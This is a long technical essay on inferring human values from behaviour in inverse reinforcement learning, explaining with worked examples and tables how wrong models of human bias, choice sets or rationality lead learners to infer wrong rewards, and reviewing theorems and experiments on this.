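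In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has β = 1 and the other β = 0.8, and the hassle of paying varies differently for each. Their chances of paying on any given day, if they haven't paid already, differ by less than half a percentage point. Heidhues and Strack prove more generally that, as long as the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, for any value of β there is some pattern of varying costs and benefits that fits the behaviour. The proof covers people who fully foresee their own bias and people who don't foresee it at all.

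In another example, the true β is 1, and the analyst knows the average payoff and how much it varies but assumes the wrong shape for its distribution. The best-fitting β then falls between 0.56 and 0.82, depending on the assumed shape. Some of these models fit almost perfectly, so the analyst could not detect the error from the data. In a variant with a true β of 0.9, observing more periods eventually pushed the estimates further from the truth.

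Real procrastinators are just as hard to diagnose. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, examined records from 173 psychology students who had a 16-week semester to take part in seven hours of experiments. Some left most of the hours until near the end. Simulated students could reproduce this pattern whether they used ordinary exponential discounting, discounted effort more steeply than reward, or did not discount at all but waited for interesting experiments. Chebolu and Dayan made the comparison by eye and did not fit the models to individual students.

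An engineer therefore can't simply replace "Alice is rational" with "Alice is a hyperbolic discounter". *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) warns that assuming the wrong bias can lead to arbitrarily bad performance. The second learner avoided this by keeping both explanations open, which left it unsure how much Alice cared.

### Ninety-nine dull days

In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that models the person as enjoying boring work will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A learner that models the goal perfectly will be right every time, but small errors in its model can bring its accuracy below 99%.

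Log-likelihoods show how small the errors can be. A model's log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what the person did, and scores nearer to zero are better. If the "enjoys dull work" model gives work a probability of 0.99 every day, it scores

99 × ln(0.99) + ln(0.01) = −0.995 − 4.605 = −5.60

A model that includes the goal and gives the same probability p to each observed action scores 100 × ln(p). It outscores the wrong theory only if p is above e^(−0.056), or about 0.946. If p is only 0.94, perhaps because the model predicts a few more days off than the person takes, it scores −6.19. A learner that started with even odds would then favour the wrong theory by 1.8 to 1.

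Longer projects require greater accuracy. In this table, the probability of work under the "enjoys dull work" model always equals the actual frequency of work.

| Length of project | Score of "enjoys dull work" | Probability per action needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | −3.25 | 0.72 |
| 100 days | −5.60 | 0.946 |
| 1,000 days | −7.91 | 0.992 |

Now suppose a shortcut to the goal appears. The "enjoys dull work" model predicts that the person will carry on as before, so an assistant relying on it might not mention the shortcut. But the person takes the shortcut. The wrong model had given this a probability of 0.01. If the goal-aware model gave it 0.94, this one observation turns odds of 1.8 to 1 for the wrong model into about 52 to 1 for the right one.

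This is a good argument for judging models by how well they predict the choices that reveal most about a person's goals, as Steinhardt and Evans suggest, rather than by their average accuracy. The data for this is hard to get. Many internet services have only brief snapshots of many different people. Those that follow individuals for years mostly record what those people do online. Such a service might record a student reading course notes most days, but not the exam and the internship that the notes were for.

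### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

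The noisy-rational model compares the chosen option with everything else that was available, so a wrong list of options leads to a wrong inference. If the shopper saw only one packet, the probability of choosing it was 1 whatever they valued, and the purchase gives no evidence of their preferences. Suppose the robot wrongly includes the second packet in the list, and thinks the shopper values one of the two at 1 and the other at 0. The arithmetic is the same as for the potato chips, so the robot is 73% sure after one purchase that the shopper prefers the flashy packet, and more than 99% sure after five. It will also predict the sixth purchase correctly, as long as the shopper keeps overlooking the cheaper packet.

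In the extreme case, the robot concludes the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person dislikes lava and has only two routes, one crossing five squares of it and the other six. They take the route with five. The robot wrongly believes that the other options were a route crossing two squares and a route crossing none. It therefore sees the person choosing the route with the most lava, which is very unlikely if they dislike lava and very likely if they love it. If each square is worth −1 or +1, at a temperature of 1, the evidence favours "loves lava" by about 160 to 1. With the correct pair of routes, the same choice would favour "dislikes lava" by 2.7 to 1.

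Freedman and colleagues tested different kinds of choice-set error in simulated lava worlds. They measured regret, which is how much less true reward the robot got than it would have with the correct set of options. The error often made no difference, and the median regret was zero for every kind. They also proved that the average regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and the mistake is equally likely in either direction.

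Mean regret was higher when the person lacked the best option. It was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all of the person's options plus some extras. When the set had extras but also left out some of the person's real options, the mean was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7. Without those options, the robot may have nothing worse to compare the person's choice with, which is how it comes to infer the opposite of the truth.

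Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring on the side of a large set. This reduces the risk of the extreme case but doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, since the robot in the peanut example goes wrong because its set is too large.

A more direct remedy is to infer what the person knew along with what they wanted. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine someone who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant but doesn't realise that the way to the bakery is through an unlocked building. In simulated mazes with similar shortcuts, the person reached the preferred goal in only one of three attempts. A learner that inferred only rewards was confidently wrong about which goal the person preferred. One that also inferred whether the person knew about the shortcuts identified the right goal, and its conclusions were closer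 to those of 100 human judges.

### Would finer predictions expose the mistake?

A critic could object that the hundred-day example is too crude, because real people don't just "work" or "not work". Somebody studying for an exam chooses particular topics, does practice papers and speeds up as the date approaches, while somebody who merely enjoyed studying would behave differently. A model with the right goal could predict all these details, so it should have a higher log-likelihood than one with the wrong goal.

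Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable, but answer it with an example from language modelling. When they wrote, in 2017, simpler models predicted the next word better than models that build parse trees, even though linguists describe sentences as trees of nested phrases. The classic example of a simpler model is the n-gram model, which uses only the last few words. Parse trees help mainly with long or nested constructions, which are too rare to affect the overall score much. Knowing a person's plans might likewise improve only a few predictions.

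Language models have changed since then, and the example now supports the reply less well. Today's chat assistants run on transformers, a kind of neural network with no built-in parse trees, so it is still true that engineers didn't need to build in grammar to get the best predictions. But these networks learn much of it by themselves, because with enough text and a flexible enough model, the rare constructions are worth learning. Transformers usually continue "the keys to the cabinet" with "are", whereas an n-gram model that sees only "the cabinet" would predict "is". Researchers have also recovered approximate parse trees from the networks' internal activity.

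The same could happen with plans. The goal-aware model lost the hundred-day contest because its predictions were slightly worse on ordinary days. A flexible network could assign a probability of 0.99 to the correct action on every day, including the last, and score about −1.0, compared with −5.6. The reply now looks weak as a prediction about which model will forecast best.

But a network can forecast day 100 without identifying what the person values. Researchers could look for parse trees inside language models because linguists had already labelled many sentences with the correct parses, but nobody has comparable labels for human values. Even if the network represents the person's plan in detail, the learner must still infer whether the plan serves something the person values or something they feel driven to do. That inference depends on the link assumption, and a mistake in that assumption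 may never reduce predictive accuracy.

### Bob the smoker

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, who has smoked for years and would continue even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may think he would go back to smoking whatever happened. Their example shows that a model can correctly predict what someone would do in situations that have never arisen and still infer the wrong values.

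In the hundred-day example, the shortcut showed which theory was wrong, but there may be no such test for Bob. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts that he will smoke tomorrow, smoke if he moves house, and turn down the treatment. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that a standard IRL algorithm would not find his true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations.

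An assistant that believes Bob values smoking has a reason to offer him cigarettes at odd moments. He would probably accept them, which would look like further confirmation of that belief. Steinhardt and Evans think the assistant should not offer them. They deny that holding back would be paternalistic, because the assistant would not be imposing anyone else's values on Bob.

This assumes that Bob doesn't value smoking, and someone who defines values as whatever a person reliably chooses would disagree. Evans and colleagues gave a clearer version earlier, in which a daily smoker regrets smoking and wishes to quit. But a learner can take that wish into account only if it assumes that what the smoker says about quitting is better evidence of their values than what they do every day.

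People judge cases like Bob's from their experience of addiction and their sense of what others care about, and such judgments are hard to write as a formal rule. One proposal is to give more weight to choices people make after careful thought, advice or a trial period. A learner would then try to predict what Bob would choose on reflection, rather than what he does when someone offers him a packet. Steinhardt and Evans think nobody has yet worked out how to turn this into a practical and safe algorithm.

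## A perfect predictor of a person, mistakes included

Bob's smoking suggested that a learner could correctly predict what a person would do in any situation and still infer the wrong values. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had isolated this difficulty two years earlier in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015). He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner can look up the person's behaviour instead of predicting it, so it only has to find "any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

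Christiano called this problem easy because a real learner would also have to estimate the table from limited data, but he still considered it wide open. In narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, people are close to rational and a simple model of random error is roughly true, so existing methods work. He doubted that these methods would work for designing a city or running a company.

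### Copying a person does not correct their mistakes

Christiano considers AI systems meant to make better decisions than the best human experts. He argues that making the model of the expert more accurate is no longer enough for these systems. A perfectly accurate model leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther", since it makes whatever choice the expert would have made. To improve on the expert, the AI has to know which parts of the expert's behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of mistakes "the main affair". Ordinary training can't supply this model of mistakes, because it rewards accurate predictions equally whether the predicted decision is good or bad.

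However, an imitator can sometimes beat the people it copies if their mistakes are scattered. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that an exact copy of a group of experts never outscores the best of them, because its expected score is the group's average. But they also trained networks on human chess games and made them favour the most common moves instead of copying the players' full range. A network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 then played at about 1500.

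Suppose a player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of four bad moves at random. An exact copy also finds the best move 60% of the time, while a copy that always plays the player's most common move finds it every time. If the player instead falls for the same trap 60% of the time, the second copy always falls for it.

Favouring common moves is itself a simple model of mistakes that treats rare choices as errors and common ones as right. It works for scattered blunders, but if applied to Alice the procrastinator, it would produce a copy that puts off every task until the last day. Even in chess, the network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of variety in the data.

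### One behaviour, several sets of values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and limitations. The person's policy π is the complete table of what they do, so

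p(R) = π

The learner is given π and has to infer p and R. The example of the guest with the bowl of potato chips shows why this is hard. The guest can take or leave a chip, and always takes it.

| Planner | Reward for taking | Reward for leaving | Predicted action | What the host should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | +1 | 0 | Takes the chip | Refill the bowl |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Takes the chip | Remove the bowl |
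| Indifferent: takes the chip whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Takes the chip | Anything, since the guest doesn't care |
| Sensible, but gives in to food within reach | −1 | 0 | Takes the chip | Remove the bowl |

All four explanations predict the guest perfectly. Watching the guest in more situations doesn't show which one is right, because the first three can fit anything the guest does. The rational planner fits if the reward is 1 for whatever the guest does in each situation and 0 for everything else. The anti-rational planner fits if that reward has its sign reversed, and the indifferent planner can store what the guest does in every situation.

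Random error doesn't help distinguish the two explanations either. The chip-lover, with a reward of +1 and a temperature of 1, took the next chip with a probability of 0.73. With a reward of −1 and a temperature of −1, the minus signs cancel in exp(value / temperature), and the probability is again 0.73. Every observation is equally likely under both explanations, so the observations don't change their relative odds under Bayes' rule.

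This is worse than the ambiguity that arises when the human model is correct. Adding 10 to the value of every option is harmless because it doesn't change which option is best. Here, the two explanations imply opposite actions for the host.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example from poker. A player holds a full house, which only one possible hand beats, and she stays in against an opponent who has been betting very confidently. She may want to win money and expect to win because the stronger hand is so rare. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action.

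### Does the simplest explanation pick out the right values?

Scientists who face several explanations that fit the same data usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. An anti-rational guest certainly seems like a strange theory. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them both. They argue that this doesn't lead to the right pair:

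1. Any pair that fits the behaviour provides a program for it: run the planner on the reward. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. A programmer can turn that shortest program into an indifferent planner with a zero reward by adding a few lines. A few lines are also enough to build a rational planner whose reward is 1 for whatever the person does, or the same pair with both signs reversed.
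3. These three odd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
4. Reversing the signs of the right planner and the right reward also takes very little code. The pair with exactly the wrong values is about as simple as the right one.
5. The right pair is probably much longer than the odd ones, so a learner that prefers short programs would reject it.

The first four steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly, but the fifth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair right if it matches human judgements about what is rational, and they argue that such a pair contains much information that isn't in the behaviour. It has to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of rationality also differ between cultures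 and between individuals. The learner can't just look up how the person would assess their own values, because that assessment can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

These points show that the right pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so the comparison between two pairs depends on the difference in their lengths. Suppose the shortest program for somebody's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits, and the indifferent pair takes 50 more. If the brain works by planning for a reward, the right pair may itself be the shortest program, which would make it 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as probable as the indifferent pair. If it takes another 10,000 bits to record which habits are biases, the right pair is less probable than the indifferent pair, by a far larger factor.

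The same style of argument would also count against using simplicity in physics, because an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens could explain the history of the universe. Yet few people doubt that simplicity helps physicists find better laws. The brain may be a harder case, since it evolved piecemeal and may not have separate parts for goals and planning, but nobody has shown that the fifth step is true.

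The fourth step is a problem even if the fifth is false. Ten extra bits would make a pair about 1,000 times less probable, so a small difference in length could still decide between the right values and their opposite. But which pair needs the extra bits depends on the programming language. A programmer could choose a language that favours the right pair, but would already have to know which pair was right.

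Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't remove the difficulty. A penalty for slow programs doesn't disfavour the indifferent planner, because it runs about as fast as the behaviour program. A rule that the planner and the reward must be similarly complex would exclude the three odd pairs, but a programmer could get around the rule by combining them, using the indifferent planner in some situations and the rational one in the rest.

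### The tired radiologist

A better predictor can do harm even without reversed values. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) discusses software that reads x-rays. Developers rarely know for certain what was wrong with each patient, so they nearly always train the software to predict what a radiologist said about the image. They want the radiologist's expert judgement, which may differ from what the radiologist says on a particular occasion. Radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. As far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

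They don't work out what would happen if developers did record it, but an example with invented numbers shows how doing so could backfire. Suppose radiologists read 1,000 scans early in their shifts and 1,000 comparable scans late. In each batch, 900 scans are easy, and the radiologists misread 45 of them. The other 100 show a faint tumour. The radiologists spot 65 of these early but only 45 late, so their total errors rise 25%, from 80 to 100.

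Two programs learn to predict the radiologist's diagnosis for each scan, and both output the one the radiologist is more likely to give. Neither can predict the slips on easy scans, so both get all of those scans right. The first program has no data on the hours worked. The radiologist reports 55% of faint tumours overall, so this program always reports them. The second program has that data, so it reports faint tumours early in the shift but labels the same kind of scan clear late in the shift.

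| | Agrees with the radiologist | Agrees with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Program without hours | 91.0% | 100% |
| Program with hours, used directly | 91.5% | 95% |
| Program with hours, always set to "fresh" | 91.0% | 100% |

The better predictor misses 100 tumours that the other program catches. In the data without hours, mistakes caused by fatigue appear as scattered errors, so choosing the most common diagnosis removes them, as in the chess games. The program with hours separates out the scans on which the most common diagnosis is wrong, and copies the wrong diagnosis.

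The developers can fix this with the same variable, by telling the second program that the radiologist has just started work, whatever the real time. It then reports every faint tumour. Without retraining the program or changing its forecasts, they have replaced the assumption that the radiologist's diagnosis is right with the assumption that a fresh radiologist's diagnosis would be right.

Extra accuracy isn't always harmful, even with the wrong link. If tired radiologists spotted only 25 of the 100 faint tumours, the overall rate would fall to 45%. The program without hours would then miss all 200 tumours, while the program with hours, used directly, would miss only 100. Setting the hours to "fresh" would again catch them all. The harm also shrinks if the programs report probabilities, since in the original example a doctor would see 45% late in the shift instead of "clear".

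The records alone can't show that "fresh" is the right setting. Choosing it requires knowing what fatigue does to people, and that setting corrects only mistakes caused by fatigue. Even a rested radiologist, for example, may feel that a positive scan is due after several clear ones in a row.

### Learning people's mistakes from data

People make so many kinds of mistake that it is natural to try learning the planner from data instead of specifying it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with twelve simulated people moving around small grids. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and half of them also made random errors. Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner. They scored each learner by the share of the maximum true reward it would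 earn by acting on the rewards it inferred.

| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Starts with a rational planner, then adjusts planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

With the perfectly rational person, the learner in the last row predicted 72.4% of moves on new maps with the same rewards but different walls. This was the best result of any learner, yet this learner's inferred rewards were almost useless. A learner with a hand-coded rational planner predicted only 25.7% of the moves, the worst result, but earned 98.1% of the possible reward.

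This is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since a learner free to choose both the planner and the reward can fit the behaviour with the wrong combination. But the learners also made different assumptions about people, so the comparison isn't a clean test of whether better prediction causes worse inference. The prediction scores are also hard to interpret, because several moves are often equally good and a learner scores lower if it predicts one the person didn't choose.

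Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighs the benefit of learning biases. When the person was perfectly rational, the network that had learned from known rewards scored 86.9%, compared with 98.1% for the hand-coded planner. But their conclusion seems too pessimistic for the full set of twelve simulated people. The hand-coded planner averaged only 71.9% across them, because it scored only 8.7% with a noisily rational person. Learning lowered the score when the rational model was right, but protected the learner when that model was badly wrong.

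The network of Schwarzer and colleagues, which uses no planner, scored close to the maximum on the benchmark made up of these twelve simulated people. It can even handle behaviour that looks anti-rational. In one set of simulated tasks, a robot arm could reach for the mirror image of its real goal. The network could learn to reverse this error because it had seen other tasks with known goals. It also learned from gestures, inferring rewards for picking up an object and moving it to a target from arms that only reached towards the target. Robots trained on those rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for robots trained on the true reward.

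This success depends on plenty of labels. In the hardest version of the pick-and-place task, the score was 78% with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, but only 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. The inferred reward sometimes had false peaks in places that the labels missed and the robot later explored, and the robot could exploit them.

The labels came from a simulator, which has an exact reward for every state. Researchers can get similar labels from people by paying them to play a game for points. A learner trained on those games would still rely on the assumption that people make the same mistakes when they run a household or choose a career.

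### Supplying what behaviour leaves out

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that nobody can deduce from observation. They compare this to the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts don't establish what ought to be. People must rely on such assumptions too, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Starting with a rational planner, as one of Shah and colleagues' learners did, is one such assumption, and it makes the reversed values less likely without requiring a full theory of human error.

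Developers of chat assistants can make more specific assumptions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises methods that assume one level of rationality for a whole scenario. If raters in that scenario tend to fall for a bias, these methods discount everybody's ratings, including those of people who avoided it. The paper argues for setting the level separately for each response. Assuming lower rationality (a higher temperature) for a suspect response makes its rating weaker evidence, but somebody still has to decide which responses are suspect.

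Another option is to intervene and see how the person reacts. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among options, such as restaurants, and learns from the results. The observer sees the choices but not how the meals turned out. Suppose a restaurant is good half the time, and a biased user remembers 40% of its bad meals as good. To this user it seems good 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. An unbiased user whose restaurant really is good 70% of the time would behave exactly the same way, so observers can't tell the two users apart, however many choices they see.

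Biechy and colleagues prove that an intervention can reveal confirmation bias, in which people discount results that contradict what they already believe. Suppose two users expect a good meal 90% of the time, with the confidence of someone who has had ten meals, nine of them good. The observer then arranges twenty bad meals in a row. An unbiased user's estimate falls to 9/30, or 30%, and they go elsewhere. A user so biased that they remember all twenty as good raises their estimate to 29/30, or 97%, and keeps coming back.

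This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. Christiano's complete table would already include the reaction to twenty bad meals, and the anti-rational and indifferent planners could reproduce that reaction too. The experiment works because Biechy and colleagues consider only two kinds of user, both of whom want good meals. Intervention can identify a bias once the designer has made that assumption.

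A learner could also accept that several sets of values remain possible and act cautiously. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose listing every reward function that fits the data and choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. Suppose removing the bowl is worth −1 to a guest who loves chips and +1 to one who wants to stop, and refilling it is worth the reverse. Either action could mean a loss of 2 compared with the better choice. Leaving the bowl alone is worth 0 to both guests, so the loss is never more than 1.

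The host can't get a better guarantee than this without assumptions about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, when every reward function is possible, any policy risks at least half the greatest possible loss. Lazzati and Metelli get stronger guarantees by assuming, for instance, that the person acts optimally or falls short by no more than a known amount. These are link assumptions, and the guarantee fails if they exclude the person's true values. A host who assumes that guests eat what they want would keep only "loves chips" on the list, calculate a worst possible loss of zero, and refill the bowl.

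## Theorems on how wrong a human model may be before the inferred values fail

Every human model leaves something out, so it matters how wrong the model can be before the learner infers the wrong values. Two groups have tried to answer this with theorems, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Hong and Bhatia conclude that better human models should lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how many reward functions the learner chooses between and how each group measures the distance between two of them.

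### How a tiny modelling error can reverse an inference

Hong and Bhatia describe a reward function by one or more numbers, θ. The learner picks the θ under which its human model gives the demonstrations the highest probability. The error in the inferred reward is the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. For the error in the human model, they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

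D = average of ln(true probability of the action / assumed probability of the action)

The average is over what the person actually does. D is zero if the model is exactly right, and large if the person often does things to which the model gives a very low probability.

Their Theorem 2 shows that a small D does not guarantee an accurate inferred θ. The theorem covers any task with continuous actions, such as steering, and any human model, set of demonstrations and tolerance ε above zero. In every such case, there is a possible person who stays within ε of the model in every situation and for every reward function, and for whom each demonstrated action is the most likely one. Yet the squared distance between this person's true θ and the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible.

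An example in the paper's appendix shows how this can happen. A person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of

a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ)

People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The learner assumes noisy rationality, which is correct except that people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick from a tiny interval around one particular number.

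Suppose the interval is at 0.99 and is 10⁻¹² wide. Someone with θ near 0 then picks from it about once in 1,700 choices, and D is only 0.012. If the learner sees a single choice and it falls inside the interval, that choice favours θ near 1 over θ near 0 by 2.7 to 1 under the learner's model, because the number is high. Under the correct model, it favours θ near 0 by more than 300 million to 1.

D is small because it averages over everything the person might do, and the person rarely picks from the interval. But the inference depends entirely on the one choice the learner saw. Hong and Bhatia consider this unlikely in practice, because the person in the proof is defined after the demonstrations, with a quirk in exactly the same place. The demonstrations also aren't typical of that person, whose other 1,699 choices would mostly look like those of somebody who prefers low numbers.

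### When a more accurate model guarantees a limit on the error

Theorem 3 is the optimistic result. If both the true behaviour and the model satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D covers only the situations the person actually gets into, and only their true reward function. The constant c comes from the strong log-concavity condition, which means that the log-probability of an action, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least c and so can't have two peaks. In Hong and Bhatia's example, making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla.

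With unlimited data, the bound follows in four steps:

1. The learner chooses the θ at which its model gives the behaviour the highest average log-probability. Because the curve bends by at least c, the score at the true θ is lower than this peak by at least c/2 times the squared error.
2. At the true θ, the model's score is lower than a perfect model's score by exactly D.
3. No model can score higher than a perfect one, so the peak is at most D above the score at the true θ.
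4. Therefore c/2 times the squared error is at most D, which rearranges to the bound.

The published proof drops a term on the grounds that it can't be negative, but it sometimes can be. The four steps above don't need that term.

Sensible people can violate the condition. In Hong and Bhatia's counterexample, someone stands in the centre of a three-by-three grid, and moving up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Up is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. A learner that sees this person go up has evidence for both a low θ and a high one. When two peaks are about equally high, a small modelling error can change which one the learner picks, and the inferred θ can jump from one end of the range to the other.

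Taken literally, the condition also excludes any situation in which people do the same thing whatever they value, such as that of the shopper who noticed only one packet of peanuts, because the curve is then flat. Hong and Bhatia expect a weaker condition to be enough, and the four steps do work if the curve bends on average across all the data, even if it is flat in some situations.

### Does every improvement to the model help?

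Hong and Bhatia's theorem sets an upper limit on the error in the learned reward, and this limit falls as the human model improves. They say that, under their assumptions, refining the human model will "monotonically improve" the accuracy of the learned reward, but the theorem doesn't prove this, because the error can rise as long as it stays below the limit.

In the party host example, suppose that a chip is worth θ to a guest, compared with leaving it, and that having the bowl within reach adds a pull of 1 unrelated to the guest's values. The guest takes a chip with probability σ(θ + 1). This guest is indifferent to chips, so θ = 0, and they take one 73% of the time. Three hosts watch for long enough to learn this rate, but they make different assumptions about the pull.

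| Assumed pull | Forecast at the true θ | D | Inferred θ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.111 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2.1 | 89% | 0.098 | −1.1 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 73% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The host who overestimates temptation has a better model than the host who ignores it, but makes a larger mistake. All three models are strongly log-concave as long as θ has a limited range. Errors that cancel can also cause a better model to produce a larger mistake, as in Milli and Dragan's example with nine data points.

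In Hong and Bhatia's experiments, the reward error fell as the model and the behaviour came closer together. They began with three small gridworlds. A simulated person could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, with lava in the way and a 30% chance of slipping at each step. The learner had to infer the goal's value. Hong and Bhatia made the simulated people more and more short-sighted, or more and more confident that they wouldn't slip, while the learner continued to assume noisy rationality. Small divergences always led to small reward errors.

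The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was by watching simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly. All these tests changed the person and kept the learner's model the same, so they show that it is easier to infer what less biased people want, which is not quite the same as showing that better models help.

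Another test did change the learner's model of the human. Hong and Bhatia trained a policy to imitate the combined play of ten people in Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's model began as a near-optimal pilot, and they mixed in the imitation policy with increasing probability until the model matched it completely. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved, and no small modelling error led to a terrible inference.

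This path is favourable because mixing in more of the truth moves the model straight towards it, so the model can't overshoot. In the chip example, an equal mixture of "no pull" and the correct model gives an inferred θ of 0.56, and the error shrinks steadily as the share of the correct model grows. An engineer who doesn't know the truth can't follow this path. The test also treats the imitation policy as the truth, so the final model is exactly right by construction. In every experiment, the learner had only one number to infer.

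The theorem alone could not have predicted these good results. Hong and Bhatia also prove that, for short-sighted people, D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. With the gridworld's five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this limit is 500. The learner was choosing a value between 1 and 4, so the squared error could never be more than 9. The guarantee is practically empty in this case, and the case for optimism depends on the experiments.

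### The right kind of bias at the wrong strength

Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality*, studied models that were further from the truth. They started from the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, and represented each bias as a change to one part of the equation. A lower discount factor makes a simulated person short-sighted, and distorted probabilities make them optimistic or pessimistic. Replacing the sum of rewards with the largest single reward makes them care only about the best moment.

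One set of tests used 20 randomly generated environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. The score was the log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward function. A learner that starts by giving all 64 equal probability and ignores the evidence has a loss of ln 64, or 4.16. A learner that wrongly assumed noisy rationality could have an even higher loss. Using the wrong model affected the loss far more than whether the person's bias made their reward function easy or hard to infer.

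In one gridworld with two rewards, a person who looks no more than four steps ahead notices only the nearer reward and goes to it. A noisy-rational learner assumes that the person considered both, so it infers that the nearer reward is worth at least nearly as much to them as the farther one, even though they may value the farther one far more.

A learner that assumed the right kind of bias often avoided most of this harm, even if it got the strength wrong. The kind didn't have to be exactly right either. When simulated people planned a fixed number of steps ahead, a learner that assumed they discounted the future steeply did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The same was true when the people discounted the future steeply and the learner assumed they planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

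These gains came from correcting the link assumption. A learner that knows people can be short-sighted no longer treats a reward they missed as one they didn't want. The results suggest that an engineer should identify the kind of bias before measuring its strength, but they don't show that better forecasts help when the link assumption is still wrong. All the people were simulated, because researchers can't assign biases to real people.

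### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023) classify errors in the human model by type instead of size. A model is robust to the process that actually produces the behaviour if it meets three conditions. With unlimited data, every reward function the learner could infer must be equivalent to the true one. The model must be able to explain whatever the person does. When the model is correct, it must also lead to a reward function equivalent to the true one.

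Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two reward functions are equivalent. The weaker standard requires them to have the same best policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if an AI system can't achieve the best policy and has to choose among the others.

| Learner's model | The best policies stay right if | The whole ranking stays right if |
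|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | the person fits the model exactly | never guaranteed, even if the model is right |
| Noisy-rational | the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | the person differs only in temperature |
| Maximal causal entropy | (no simple rule) | the person differs only in the weight on randomness |

The noisy-rational model can infer the right values even if people don't make errors at the exponential rate in its formula, as long as the best action is still the most common one in every situation. Scattered blunders in chess meet this condition, but Alice's procrastination doesn't.

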